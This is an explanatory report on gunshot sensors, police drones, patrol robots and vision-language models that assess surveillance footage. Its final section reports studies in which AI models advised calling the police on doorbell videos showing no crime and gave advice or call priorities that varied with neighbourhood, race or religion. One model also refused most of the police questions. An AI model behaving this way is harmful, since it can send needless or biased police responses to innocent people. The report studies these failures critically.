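ShotSpotter uses about 20 sensors per square mile, fixed to buildings and streetlights. Software picks out sounds that resemble gunfire and works out where they came from, mainly by comparing when the sound reached each sensor. For two sensors, A and B:

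**distance to A − distance to B = speed of sound × (arrival time at A − arrival time at B)**

Sound travels about 343 metres a second. If a gunshot reaches sensor A half a second before sensor B, the gun is about 170 metres closer to A. The points that fit this description form a curve on the map. A third sensor gives a second curve, and the gun was roughly where the two cross. *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the estimates in an early field trial in Redwood City, California, were off by an average of 25 feet. In another trial there, the sensors detected about 80% of test shots, though the testers fired blanks, which sound different from live rounds.

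An employee of the company then listens to the recording and decides whether the sound was gunfire or something else, such as fireworks. The company guarantees customers that detection and review together take less than 60 seconds on average. The reviewer's decision isn't always final. A ShotSpotter analyst testified that staff change classifications "per the instruction of the customer", according to a Delaware court cited in the legal paper *Operational Agency* (2026). Police may have good reasons to ask for a correction, but an alert they helped classify is weaker evidence in a prosecution.

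In Chicago, confirmed alerts went to police analysts, who asked the city's emergency centre to send officers. An alert had the same priority as a 911 call about a threat to life (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024, draft of *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*). Officers had to search for victims, witnesses and evidence within 25 metres of the reported spot.

Officers responding to gunshot sensor alerts arrived knowing where the sound came from but little about who was there. In March 2021, a Chicago officer responding to an alert shot and killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026).

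### What the inspector general found

The figures at the start of this section come from the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). The 4,556 cases are 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% if we exclude the 8,346 alerts for which police had recorded no outcome.

The other 90% or so of the alerts were not necessarily false. Someone can fire into the air and drive away before the police come. A revolver leaves no cartridge cases on the ground, and officers searching a dark street can miss those that a pistol leaves. Finding a gun does not always confirm an alert either, because officers sometimes found one on a person or in a car with no proof that it had fired the shots. The police records are not enough to determine the system's precision, and the 9.1% is closer to the share of alerts that were useful.

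The company has advertised 97% accuracy, but Topper and Ferrazares note that nobody had independently tested that figure. Both percentages could be right if most gunfire leaves nothing for the police to find. Staged tests with live rounds, fireworks and backfiring cars would help settle this, and a city could require them in its contract.

The inspector general also found that officers documented at least one stop after 1,056 of the alerts and recovered a gun in 152 of those cases. Some officers also used the frequency of alerts in an area to justify stops unrelated to any particular alert. In a sample of 72 other stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter, 10 gave this reason, and only one of those 10 stops led to an arrest. Officers stopped one man who had made a rude gesture at them and had something heavy in his pocket. They wrote that the many alerts nearby made them think it might be a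 gun, but they found no weapon.

False alerts could therefore harm people long after officers leave, by giving a neighbourhood an exaggerated reputation for gunfire. In an August 2025 settlement, Chicago agreed that an alert alone does not justify a stop or a pat-down, according to *Operational Agency*. That wording does not settle how much weight officers may give an alert when they combine it with other facts.

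### Faster police, but no fewer shootings

Piza and colleagues studied ShotSpotter in Kansas City, Missouri, and Chicago, in what they believe is the largest study of gunshot detection. Kansas City installed the system over 3.5 square miles in 2012, and Chicago expanded its coverage to about 100 square miles in 2017 and 2018. Using data through the end of 2019, the researchers compared streets in the covered areas with streets elsewhere in the same city, weighted so that their earlier crime trends matched.

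The table shows the average number of seconds officers took to reach the scene, based on location data from patrol cars.

| Incident | Kansas City, alert | Kansas City, 911 call | Chicago, alert | Chicago, 911 call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shots fired | 267 | 391 | 139 | 149 |
| Non-fatal shooting | 428 | 383 | 85 | 95 |
| Fatal shooting | 140 | 418 | 63 | 60 |

Gunshot sensor alerts brought officers to reports of shots fired about two minutes sooner in Kansas City, but only 10 seconds sooner in Chicago. Chicago's police had reported a gap of more than two minutes, based on arrival times that officers logged themselves, according to South Side Weekly. Unlike the police figure, the measurement by Piza and colleagues started when a patrol car came within 500 metres of the scene, so it leaves out any time gained by learning of the gunfire earlier. In Kansas City, alerts came an average of 93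 seconds before the first 911 call, according to *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* (Piza, 2024).

Officers also collected more evidence. In Kansas City, they submitted 30% more ballistic evidence to the national database that links cartridge cases to guns. In Chicago, they were 45% more likely to recover a gun after a fatal shooting in the covered areas. But neither city's police solved a significantly larger share of fatal or non-fatal shootings.

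Shootings did not fall either. Chicago's covered areas had an average of 15.6 more fatal and 77.5 more non-fatal shootings than the comparison predicted. The microphones are unlikely to have caused this difference. The city put them where violence was worst, and the weighted streets used for comparison may not have matched those areas well enough. The result therefore shows no sign of a reduction, but it does not prove harm.

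In Kansas City, police were 18% more likely to classify a report of shots fired as unfounded if it came from the area covered by the sensors. Piza writes in Route Fifty's *What cities should know about ShotSpotter technology* (2024) that false alerts are one viable explanation. Another is that sensors report gunfire when there is no caller to tell officers what happened.

### The cost to other callers

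In Newark, camera operators' reports waited in the queue behind urgent calls. Chicago gave gunshot alerts top priority, so other people waited instead.

Topper and Ferrazares measured ShotSpotter's effect on police response times using its staggered introduction in 12 of Chicago's 22 police districts. They compared the change in response times when a district got the sensors with the change in districts that did not have them at that time. The data covered 2016 to 2022 and included only the most urgent 911 calls, excluding ShotSpotter alerts.

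The published version, Topper and Ferrazares (2026), found that dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer to calls unrelated to gunfire, and that officers arrived 13% later. In the draft, the delays were about one minute before dispatch and nearly two before arrival. The chance of an arrest fell by 9%. About 3% of urgent calls had led to an arrest, so this is roughly three fewer arrests per 1,000 calls.

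Alerts led to about 70 dispatches a day, each taking around 20 minutes at the scene. With more than three officers on a typical response, the total was about 75 officer-hours a day. That is a small part of a large police force's time, but waiting times can rise much faster than workload. In the simplest model of a queue, with one patrol car and calls arriving at random:

**average wait = average time per job × u ÷ (1 − u)**

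Here *u* is the share of time the car is busy. If *u* rises from 80% to 84%, the car does 5% more work but callers wait 31% longer. A district has many cars, so the real figures will differ, but waits will still grow faster than workload as spare capacity shrinks. In the draft's data, delays were longer on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts, as this explanation predicts.

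The study has some weaknesses. Officers did not record their arrival time for about 45% of calls, though the dispatch times were complete. Chicago was also opening new police analysis centres around the same time. The results held up when Topper and Ferrazares accounted for the centres, but not when they left out the districts that never got ShotSpotter. Even so, the study is good evidence that the alerts delayed help for other people.

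Piza and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Philadelphia that supports the same conclusion. The trial added another vendor's gunshot sensors to 17 camera sites and left 17 others as controls. Over eight months, police responses to gunshot incidents rose by 259% around the sensors, but confirmed shootings did not rise significantly.

Responding to an alert can still be worthwhile if it leads police to a dying victim nobody has reported. But a dispatcher choosing between an alert and a call about a break-in needs to know how likely each is to involve someone in danger. The inspector general's figures don't support giving every alert the highest priority. A city could instead rank alerts by the number of shots or by whether anyone has also called 911, though ranking by calls would put unreported victims last.

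### The company's reply

SoundThinking argues that critics judge its product by the wrong standard. In *Dr. Eric Piza Research on ShotSpotter*, the company says it does not claim that ShotSpotter alone can reduce shootings or solve more cases. It says the greatest benefit is saving lives, because officers can reach victims even when nobody has reported the shooting.

SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* mainly cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate that the system saved about 85 lives a year in Chicago. It says the researchers compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with sensors and districts without them. Victims were about four percentage points less likely to die where there were sensors, and the overall death rate was 17%. Applying that difference to the 2,124 shootings in covered areas in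 2023 gives about 85 lives.

The researchers estimate a roughly three-in-four chance that the system saves lives on this scale, which is encouraging but well short of the usual standard for a statistical finding. The death rate could also fall without the system saving anyone. For example, if 17 of 100 known victims die and the sensors reveal 30 more who survive, the rate drops from 17% to 13%. This effect should be limited because hospitals already report many gunshot wounds to police.

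Piza and colleagues summarise a study of 627 shootings in Camden, New Jersey. Police took victims to hospital themselves in 36% of cases that began with a gunshot sensor alert, compared with 4% of those that began with a 911 call. Help arrived faster in the cases that began with an alert, but there was no significant difference in deaths.

SoundThinking also relies on research that found only 12% of gunfire leads to a 911 call. That research counted every alert as real gunfire. If half the alerts were false and nobody called about those, the true figure would be 24%. Much gunfire would still go unreported, but the sensors would fill a smaller gap.

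SoundThinking has a stronger criticism of *Chicago After Shotspotter*, an analysis by the UChicago Justice Project, a different group at the same university. The analysis found that police reached urgent calls 4.2 minutes faster after Chicago switched the sensors off in September 2024. SoundThinking points out that it compares summer with winter, and that response times also improved by two minutes in areas that had never had sensors. Both points are fair and make the analysis weak evidence. But they don't apply to the study by Topper and Ferrazares, which accounted for the date and used other districts as controls. SoundThinking's reply does not mention that study.

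### Cities in 2026

Many cities still want the technology. Detroit's council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew its $2.1 million ShotSpotter contract, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). On 2 December, Phoenix agreed to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on a rival system, FireFLY. Buchanan reports in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (2026) that an internal police evaluation found response times in the target areas had fallen from 18 minutes to 12. Crime also fell, but a Phoenix police commander acknowledged that too many things had changed to credit FireFLY.

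Chicago voters overwhelmingly backed the return of gunshot detection in November 2026 (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). Two weeks later, the city council gave the city's procurement chief 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

The city had asked bidders for alerts within 60 seconds and "95% accuracy", according to WTTW News. The accuracy target could mean that 95% of alerts must be real gunfire, or that the system must detect 95% of gunfire. A vendor could meet either target by adjusting the alert threshold, so the contract needs a separate figure for each.

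The case for buying gunshot sensors is strongest where police have time to spare. Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* argues that even a reduction in homicides too small to measure could justify a price of $65,000 to $90,000 per square mile a year. That is possible, because a single life is worth a great deal, but the same reasoning applies to the small, unmeasured harms that occur when police respond more slowly to everyone else.

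### Drones sent ahead of the police

Sending a drone to view the scene before dispatching a patrol car could save police time. Police in Chula Vista, California, began doing this in October 2018, in a programme they call "drone as first responder". An officer in the control room monitors incoming 911 calls and decides which ones merit a flight. The drone takes off from a rooftop, and a remote pilot controls it and its camera while officers on their way to the scene watch the video.

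Newer drones can automatically leave a docking station, fly to an address or to the coordinates of a gunshot alert, avoid obstacles and return to recharge. In ordinary police use, a person still approves the launch, decides where to point the camera and judges what it shows, but automation bias could make the approval a formality.

Chula Vista's police report that drones typically arrive in about two minutes and that between a fifth and a quarter of flights made a patrol trip unnecessary. However, officers choose which calls get a drone, and they might have cancelled some of those trips anyway. If drones could have ruled out a quarter of Chicago's former gunshot alerts, they would have saved about 19 of the 75 officer-hours spent on them each day. But a drone cannot easily see a cartridge case on the pavement or a victim in a hallway, so video of an empty street is poor evidence that nobody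 fired.

A drone passes over everyone between its base and the call, unlike a fixed camera. Dhruv Mehrotra and Jesse Marx examined nearly 10,000 Chula Vista flights for *WIRED* in 2024. They estimated that an average flight could expose about 4,700 residents to the camera, and found that drones flew over people in poorer neighbourhoods more often. About one in 10 flights had no stated purpose and no matching 911 call. Some neighbourhoods have more emergency calls, which explains part of the imbalance but not the flights without a recorded reason.

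The footage is hard for outsiders to check. When a local newspaper publisher requested a month of footage, the city treated all of it as exempt investigative records. A California appeals court ruled in December 2023 that the city could not withhold every video on that ground, because some flights concerned matters such as a stranded motorist.

Private security companies are adopting the same model. In 2025 Flock Safety, an American surveillance company that already sold drones to police, began offering them to businesses. Keith Kauffman, a former police chief who runs its drone programme, told *MIT Technology Review* that a shop's security staff could launch one after suspected shoplifters and have it follow their car. A guard on foot would normally give up at the edge of the car park. If the guard was mistaken, the drone could follow an innocent customer along public roads, and the police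 might receive the video before anyone had checked what the customer did.

Aviation rules have limited such flights more than privacy law has. Since 2016, US rules have required the pilot of a small commercial drone to keep it in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. In 2025 the FAA made waivers much quicker to obtain for police programmes, and that August it proposed general rules that would let approved operators fly drones beyond the pilot's sight without individual waivers. The proposal shifts some responsibility from the individual pilot to the organisation, which suits drones that mostly fly themselves. It covers flight safety, so the deployer would still have to decide whether an alarm justifies a launch. Ring's indoor drone needs no such permission because the FAA does not regulate flights inside a home.

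## Patrol robots in American cities

Like a drone, a patrol robot brings a camera to the scene, but it moves at walking pace. Owners also hope the sight of it will deter offenders, but deterrence is much harder to test than whether the robot reaches an alarm in time.

### What the robots do on their own

The best-known model, Knightscope's K5, is egg-shaped and weighs about 400 pounds. It has four cameras and a top speed of 3 miles an hour, and it cannot climb stairs, according to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*. Passers-by can press a button to talk to a person.

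Wheeled patrol robots generally navigate by comparing sensor readings with a stored map, and they stop or steer around anything not on it. This method works best in places that change little, and is harder to use in stations and airports because people, luggage and barriers keep moving.

The city of Salem, Oregon, rented three smaller robots from Daxbot for a downtown car park. When a robot detects a person, Daxbot staff start watching its video live, according to the City of Salem's *Security Robot to Launch at Pringle Parkade* (2026). They then decide whether to call the city's security contractor, for problems such as loitering, or the police, for problems such as a car crash (Salem Reporter, *City tests security robots in Salem parking garage*). The robot can also play a recorded message: "You are trespassing. Leave the premises immediately."

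The robot drives, films and detects people, while remote staff interpret the footage and decide whether to escalate. Most of its detections are probably correct but useless. The Salem patrols, for example, began at 4 p.m., when most people in a car park are there to collect their cars.

Recorded warnings also stop working once people learn that nothing happens if they ignore them. In Tempe, Arizona, a man posted a video of himself outwitting a Daxbot that had ordered him to leave. He went back often, and later noticed that the robots no longer told him he was trespassing. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* quotes him as saying that they would "stop, look at me, and then just keep going really slow."

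### Counting the cancellations

That August 2026 article also contains the best available count of security robot deployments. Reporters at Proof News, a nonprofit outlet working with 404 Media, searched news coverage and contacted contract holders. They found at least 21 deployments since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. Knightscope had the most contracts and most of the cancellations.

The count probably misses many private sites, which rarely make the news. In September 2024 Knightscope announced that its robots had reached the tenth property of a single casino operator, under an agreement that could extend to 43. Those ten properties alone would equal almost half of the 21 programmes counted. But some owners did not reply to the reporters, so more of the 21 may have ended than the reporters could confirm.

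Contracts also end for reasons other than the robot's performance. Montgomery County, Maryland, dropped a robot from a car park in Silver Spring after residents and lawmakers objected to the surveillance, according to Fox 5 DC's *Montgomery County ends security robot pilot program amid community concerns about surveillance*. Much of the distrust came from the immigrant community.

Contract renewals are equally ambiguous evidence of whether the robots work. BriefGlance's *Knightscope Secures $2M in Contracts, Expanding Autonomous Security Footprint* reports that a large American health system has renewed with Knightscope for a ninth year and an entertainment company for an eighth. These customers are presumably satisfied, but they might be satisfied with a cheap, visible sign of security even if it has no effect on crime.

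### Four trials

| Site | Trial | Cost | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Square station, New York | Nearly six months, 2023–24 | $12,250 | City did not renew |
| San Antonio airport | One month, 2024 | $21,000 for a full year | Airport declined the full year |
| Dublin, Ohio | July 2025 to May 2026 | $67,548 after a refund | City ended the agreement |
| Salem, Oregon | February to April 2026 | About $11,000 for the first two months | City had no further funding |

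San Antonio gave its K5 the most specific job. Staff often set off door alarms in the airport's secured areas by accident, and federal rules require a response each time. The robot was supposed to drive to the door so that someone in the command centre could check the badge of the person there through its camera, according to the San Antonio Report.

An airport spokesperson told Proof News that the robot was slow to respond to door alarms and had trouble scanning badges, communicating and finding its way. Knutsson, a technology columnist, adds that the camera focus and the live video and audio were unreliable. Better software might fix these faults, but not the robot's speed. At 3 miles an hour, a K5 needs nearly four minutes to cover 300 metres, and whoever opened the door may have gone by then, whereas a fixed camera beside the door would show them at once.

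The airport handled the purchase well, though. It chose a task whose success was easy to judge and a contract it could leave after 30 days, so it learned within a month that the robot was unsuitable.

In New York, Mayor Eric Adams promoted the K5 as labour below the minimum wage, at $9 an hour, and said it would patrol the Times Square station from midnight to 6 a.m. But a police officer regularly accompanied it, partly to protect it from vandals. The robot went into storage in early December, about two months before the pilot ended. Even if it had patrolled for every planned hour of its roughly ten weeks in service, the city would have paid about $29 an hour, plus the officer's wages.

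Dublin, a city outside Columbus, put a K5 robot in a public car park. Vugrincic (2026) reports in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* that the robot identified no criminal incidents and helped with no tickets or arrests in nearly ten months. The city had also paid for a second robot to patrol a park but never deployed it. The pilot cost about $230 for each day the first robot was in place.

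The robot found nothing in ten months, but that doesn't show whether it failed. It would have had the same record if it had scared off every offender, or if nobody committed crimes in the car park. To tell these possibilities apart, Dublin needed to know how many incidents the car park had before the robot came and how many incidents people reported while it was there. According to Knutsson, the city collected no other performance measures. It also added gate arms and mirrors at the car park, so any fall in crime would have been hard to attribute to the robot.

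Salem had a similar problem. A police sergeant told Proof News that complaints about the car park were "drastically down" after the robots left, but it was unclear whether traffic-calming devices or a lasting effect of the patrols had caused this. Someone comparing only before and after could even conclude that removing the robots had reduced complaints.

### People in the robot's way

In 2016 a Knightscope robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley rolled over the foot of a 16-month-old boy. The company apologised for the "freakish accident" and said that the robot had veered to avoid the boy, who ran backwards into it. If this account is right, the robot detected the boy but failed to avoid him. Steering around a toddler requires predicting where he will go next, so a heavy machine near small children should probably stop instead. One known injury is not enough to calculate an accident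 rate without the number of hours the robots have driven among people.

The following year the San Francisco SPCA, an animal shelter, rented a K5 for about $6 an hour, less than half the city's minimum wage. News reports said the shelter was using the robot to deter homeless people from camping nearby. The shelter then received hundreds of messages inciting violence and vandalism against it and gave up the robot, according to *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* (Morris, 2017). The city had already told the shelter to stop using the robot on pavements without approval.

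Knightscope replied that the shelter had brought in the robot for protection, not to clear homeless people from the area. But a robot that patrols a pavement where people sleep will disturb them night after night, whatever its owner intends. The company's marketing also weakens its defence. Knightscope's *It's All About the Results!* (2026), a one-page sheet of customer results, describes one site's earlier problem as "Frequent Vandalism from Nearby Homeless Encampment" and reports no incidents after the robot arrived.

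Surveillance is a wider worry than physical contact. Some patrol robots can carry facial recognition and number-plate readers. *What the Watchbot Sees* draws on contracts, emails and a company slideshow that show how much information Knightscope's robots can gather and how they can track people. For this reason, Guariglia (2021), in *Police Robots Are Not a Selfie Opportunity, They're a Privacy Disaster*, objects to police using them. The robots' friendly appearance may make the problem worse, because people posing for pictures with one are probably not thinking about what it records.

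### Testing the maker's results

Knightscope's sheet compares six customers before and after they got robots. At a police department in Los Angeles County, crime reports fell from 48 to 26 (46%) and citations from 120 to 38 (68%). Knightscope gives no dates and does not say how long either period lasted. Citations also depend on officers' discretion, so they can fall without a drop in offences.

Chance alone would rarely produce such a large fall in crime reports at a site chosen in advance. If the two periods were equally long and crimes occurred at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from a 13% fall to a 66% fall.

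However, customers tend to rent robots after a bad year, and unusually high counts tend to fall by themselves (regression to the mean), as they may have done in Newark and Croydon.

If 100 car parks each averaged 37 crimes a year (halfway between Knightscope's two figures) and nothing about them changed, about five would record 48 or more in any one year by chance. Their managers would be the most likely to rent a robot. A car park that recorded 48 crimes would record 37 on average the next year, a fall of 23%, with or without a robot.

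Regression to the mean could therefore account for half of the fall in Los Angeles County, and the selection of sites could account for the rest. About one in 27 of these imaginary car parks would record 26 crimes or fewer by chance the next year, and a company with many customers can choose which results to advertise. Real crime counts vary more, so such falls are more common.

The Las Vegas result is even more vulnerable to this problem. A 640-home housing complex had been among the top three sites for 911 calls and later dropped out of the top ten. A site that ranks that high has usually had some bad luck as well as underlying trouble, so it is likely to drop afterwards.

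Knightscope's most impressive figure comes from a San Francisco parking structure, where crimes fell from an average of 20 a month to two in a whole year. A 99% fall is too large to be random variation, so either the crime itself or how people recorded it must have changed. The robot may have caused the fall, but so may new gates, extra guards or a change of management, and the sheet doesn't include enough information to tell which.

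A control site could have changed the Los Angeles County result. If crimes at a similar car park nearby had fallen from 50 to 38 over the same period, the formula from the camera research would give a relative effect size of (48 × 38) ÷ (26 × 50), or 1.40. That is a fall of 29% relative to the control site, instead of 46%, and the confidence interval would include no effect.

### A trial that would settle it

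Robots should be easier to test than fixed cameras, because their owners can move them. Researchers could recruit several dozen car parks, pair those with similar crime records and toss a coin to decide which of each pair gets a robot for a year.

If the sites averaged 37 crimes a year, a year-long trial would need about 18 sites in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% fall in crime, which is the average fall with cameras that people watch live. This assumes that crime varies only by chance, so doubling the number of sites would make the result more reliable. A year is long enough for the novelty of the robots to wear off.

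The researchers should count crimes from police records and a survey of car park users, not from the robot's detections. They should check whether crime moved to nearby streets and publish the results from every site, including those where nothing improved.

A buyer also needs to know whether spending the same money on other security measures would achieve more. To test this, a third group of car parks could get fixed cameras or a few hours of guard patrols at the same cost as a robot. In Salem, the robots cost $12 an hour, a third of the price of a guard, and a camera system that only recorded would have cost $187,000 to install.

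Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Proof News that the robots are "a form of security theater, more optics than results". Without a trial of this kind, his view is no better proven than Knightscope's. The company has more reason to pay for one because it asks customers to rely on its figures.

### Back to human guards

In February 2026 Knightscope bought Event Risk, which supplies armed and unarmed guards, for about $18 million. In its announcement, Knightscope (2026) noted that companies selling only technology usually cannot send licensed people to respond. This was a gap in its own product, because a K5 that finds a burglar can film him and call for help but do little else.

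The guards soon brought in most of the company's revenue. Knightscope (2026) reported that they earned about $2.4 million in March, their first full month, out of $6.0 million for the whole quarter. At that rate, they would have earned about $7.2 million of the $9.0 million that Knightscope (2026) reported for the second quarter. The company's rapid growth in 2026 is therefore poor evidence of growing demand for robots.

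The company's finances also matter to its customers, because its robots depend on its technicians and remote staff. It lost $14.1 million in the second quarter. Its losses since it was founded had reached $237 million by the end of March, and its auditor expressed substantial doubt that it could stay in business, according to Knightscope's *Form 10-Q* (2026). (404 Media reported that the company was $273 million in debt, but its borrowings were only about $4.6 million.)

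Combining robots and guards in one company could make it clearer who is responsible for a mistake. Knightscope now describes a process in which a remote supervisor assesses the risk and decides whether to escalate, a guard responds on site, and police come if the legal threshold is met. It calls the supervisor "the accountable human in the loop". A customer would at least have one company to hold responsible, instead of a robot vendor and a guard contractor who could blame each other.

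Robots may be easier to justify where they replace a person in danger, such as in a collapsing building, because they can be useful there without deterring crime. New York's police stopped using Spot, Boston Dynamics' dog-shaped robot, in 2021 after a public outcry, but brought several back two years later for places too dangerous for police or firefighters. Robot dogs also patrolled two stadiums at the 2026 World Cup, though 404 Media does not report any results from them.

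### Robots as security weaknesses

A patrol robot from any manufacturer can also weaken the security of the site it guards because of how it is designed. It carries cameras and usually a map of the building, and it needs a network connection so that remote staff can see its video. An intruder who took over that connection could learn where the guards are or drive the robot away from a door. Someone with no computer skills could block its path.

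On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission restricted foreign-made mobile robots on national security grounds. The security agencies behind the decision warned that hostile actors could use the robots' data to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots" (FCC, 2026). New models can no longer get the approval required for import or sale in the United States unless the Department of War exempts them. The restriction covers humanoid, four-legged, wheeled and tracked robots, according to the law firm Sidley (2026).

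Owners can keep their existing robots, and shops can keep selling models that the commission has approved, according to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026). Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that those robots may receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029. If the updates stop then, any weaknesses that researchers find later will remain unfixed, making the robots easier to attack.

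A robot's country of manufacture is only a rough guide to its security. Foreign ownership may give a hostile government more influence over the maker, but an American robot with a weak password is also easy to take over. Customers would learn more by paying testers to try to hijack the robot before it starts work.

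## Language models that judge whether to call the police

Unlike a gun detector, which detects only guns, a vision-language model takes in both images and text and can be set to detect whatever its user describes in writing. It can also recommend what to do next. Security companies now use such models to filter alerts and speak to people on camera, and at least one company markets a model that escalates incidents to the police.

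### Describing a scene and applying an instruction

Google's home cameras used to send alerts such as "person detected". According to Google's *Gemini for Home*, cameras using the company's Gemini model can send alerts that describe what the person is doing, such as a postal driver leaving a package on the porch and walking away.

To describe a video, software typically picks a series of still frames from it. The language model converts the frames and a written instruction into numbers it can process together, then generates a reply piece by piece. The reply can be a description, a yes or no, or advice. The wording of the instruction largely determines how readily the model flags an event, much as the alert threshold does for a single-purpose detector.

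Suppose a camera films a man walking along a row of parked cars at night and trying several door handles. He may be a thief looking for an unlocked car, or he may have borrowed a friend's car and forgotten which one it is. The owner of the car park could give the model any of these instructions:

| Instruction | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Report any crime in progress | Perhaps no alert, because he has not opened a car or taken anything |
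| Report suspicious behaviour | Depends on what the model treats as suspicious, which could include the darkness or his clothes |
| Report anyone who tries the doors of two or more cars | Alert |
| Say whether to call the police | Depends on how serious the model considers the scene and how cautious it is |

The third instruction is the easiest to check, because anyone can watch the video and count the doors. It also lets the owner decide what counts as suspicious. But it would flag the forgetful borrower and miss a thief who smashes the window of the first car he reaches.

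### The 2024 study of doorbell videos

In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) compared two of these questions on real footage. They used 928 videos from 2019 that owners of Amazon's Ring cameras had shared online from the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas. Each video lasted less than a minute and showed one person. Paid annotators labelled 39% as showing a theft, a break-in or an attempted break-in. In the rest, people came to the door, left again or talked to a resident.

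The researchers gave up to ten frames from each video to three leading models of the time. They asked each model whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether the police should be called, repeating each question three times.

| Share of answers | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crime is happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| Call the police, all videos | 20% | 46% | 44% |
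| Call the police, videos with no crime | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

GPT-4's figures exclude its refusals, which made up 81% of its responses to the police question. The models hardly ever said that a video showed a crime, though two in five did, but they often advised calling the police. In effect, their threshold was very strict for identifying a crime and loose for recommending a call to the police.

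Claude's recommendations barely distinguished videos that showed a crime from those that did not. The published counts imply that it recommended calling the police for about 47% of videos with a crime and 43% of those without one. About 41% of the videos for which it recommended calling showed a crime, compared with 39% of all the videos. For Gemini, the share was about 49%. If only one in 100 videos from a doorbell camera showed a crime, the same error rates would reduce Gemini's share to about 1.5%.

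The models also disagreed with each other. GPT-4 and Gemini gave different types of answer for 30% of videos, Gemini and Claude for 65%, and GPT-4 and Claude for 77%. Some of this disagreement is less serious than it sounds, because Claude often replied that it could not tell, which the researchers counted as different from a yes or a no.

After adjusting for the activity, the time of day and other factors, Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in neighbourhoods with a larger share of white residents. The estimated gap between a neighbourhood with only white residents and one with no white residents was 31 percentage points for GPT-4 and 16 for Gemini. The researchers had not told the models where the videos came from, so the models may have responded to houses, streets or other visible details.

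However, the simpler comparisons gave mixed results. When a video showed a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in majority-white areas (65%) than elsewhere (52%). When a video showed no crime, no model recommended calling the police significantly more often in one kind of area than the other. GPT-4's result is also based on only the 257 videos for which it gave an answer. Darker skin did not make any model significantly more likely to recommend calling the police. The study is good evidence that something besides the person's conduct affected the advice, but weaker evidence about which neighbourhoods would receive more unnecessary police visits.

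### What researchers have retested

Nobody appears to have published a test of models from 2025 or 2026 on these 928 videos, so it is unknown how often current models would recommend calling the police when no crime is visible, or whether the neighbourhood pattern persists. Researchers have tested newer models for demographic differences, sensitivity to wording and consistency, but with other material.

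*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor on demographics. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 15 pairs of invented emergency call transcripts. The calls in each pair differed in one detail, such as whether the caller described a suspect as a Black man. The models assigned each call one of five priority levels. Each model classified both calls in every pair 30 times in each of two languages, for a total of 19,800 classifications.

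The added detail barely changed the priority of calls that described violence in progress, shifting it by an average of 0.015 levels. The average shift was 0.207 levels for ambiguous calls, such as those about loitering or an abandoned bag. The call about the man trying car doors is closer to the ambiguous group.

Cues about a man's race or religion sometimes lowered a call's priority. A sign that a man was Muslim raised the priority of a call about a bag he had left in the subway, but lowered the priority of a call about him loitering near a monument. When a caller reported that a man had followed her home, the models gave the English version of the call a lower priority on average if she described him as Black. The lower priority could protect an innocent man from a hasty police response, but it could also leave a frightened caller waiting longer. A developer who corrects only for excessive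 suspicion would miss cases where the models give a call too little priority.

Wording still strongly affects results on video. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to find abnormal behaviour in surveillance clips one to three seconds long. With one general instruction and three-second clips, every alert was correct, but the model caught only 4% of the abnormal clips. When the researchers added a list of events to look for, such as fighting and theft, it caught 53%, and 81% of its alerts were correct. On a second set of videos, the best combination of instruction and clip length caught only a third of the abnormal clips. A model with these results would raise few false alarms but miss too many incidents to be a good substitute for a guard. Flash Lite is a lightweight model from 2025, so stronger current models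 may do better.

Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*, tested six small models on a standard set of 290 surveillance clips, about half of them abnormal. These are results for the best of the six, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, under three instructions:

| Instruction | Abnormal clips caught | Precision | Seconds per clip |
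|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 87% | 94% | 3.7 |
| Question with labelled examples | 30% | 100% | 4.1 |
| Question with a request to reason step by step | 33% | 100% | 17.5 |

Surprisingly, examples and careful reasoning made the model miss most of the abnormal clips here. Additional training on surveillance footage made the smaller models more consistent across instructions. Before this training, for example, Gemma caught between 59% and 98% of abnormal clips, depending on which of four instructions it received. Afterwards, it caught about 95% with all four. However, the training clips came from the same collection as the test clips, so the improvement may not carry over to a customer's cameras.

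The published figures also imply that Qwen wrongly flagged about 6% of normal clips. At a site where one clip in 1,000 was abnormal, about 1% of the clips it flagged would be abnormal, instead of 94%.

The speed of such a model limits how much video it can process. Suppose a station with 300 cameras sends the model one clip per camera every minute. At 3.7 seconds a clip, the station would need about 19 of the two-processor workstations used in the test, or 88 with step-by-step reasoning. *Federated Binary Gating with Server-Side Vision-Language Inference for Surveillance Anomaly Classification* (2026) proposes first running a detector that needs less computing power and sending only selected videos to the language model. The language model can then remove some of the detector's false alerts, but it cannot recover events that the detector discarded.

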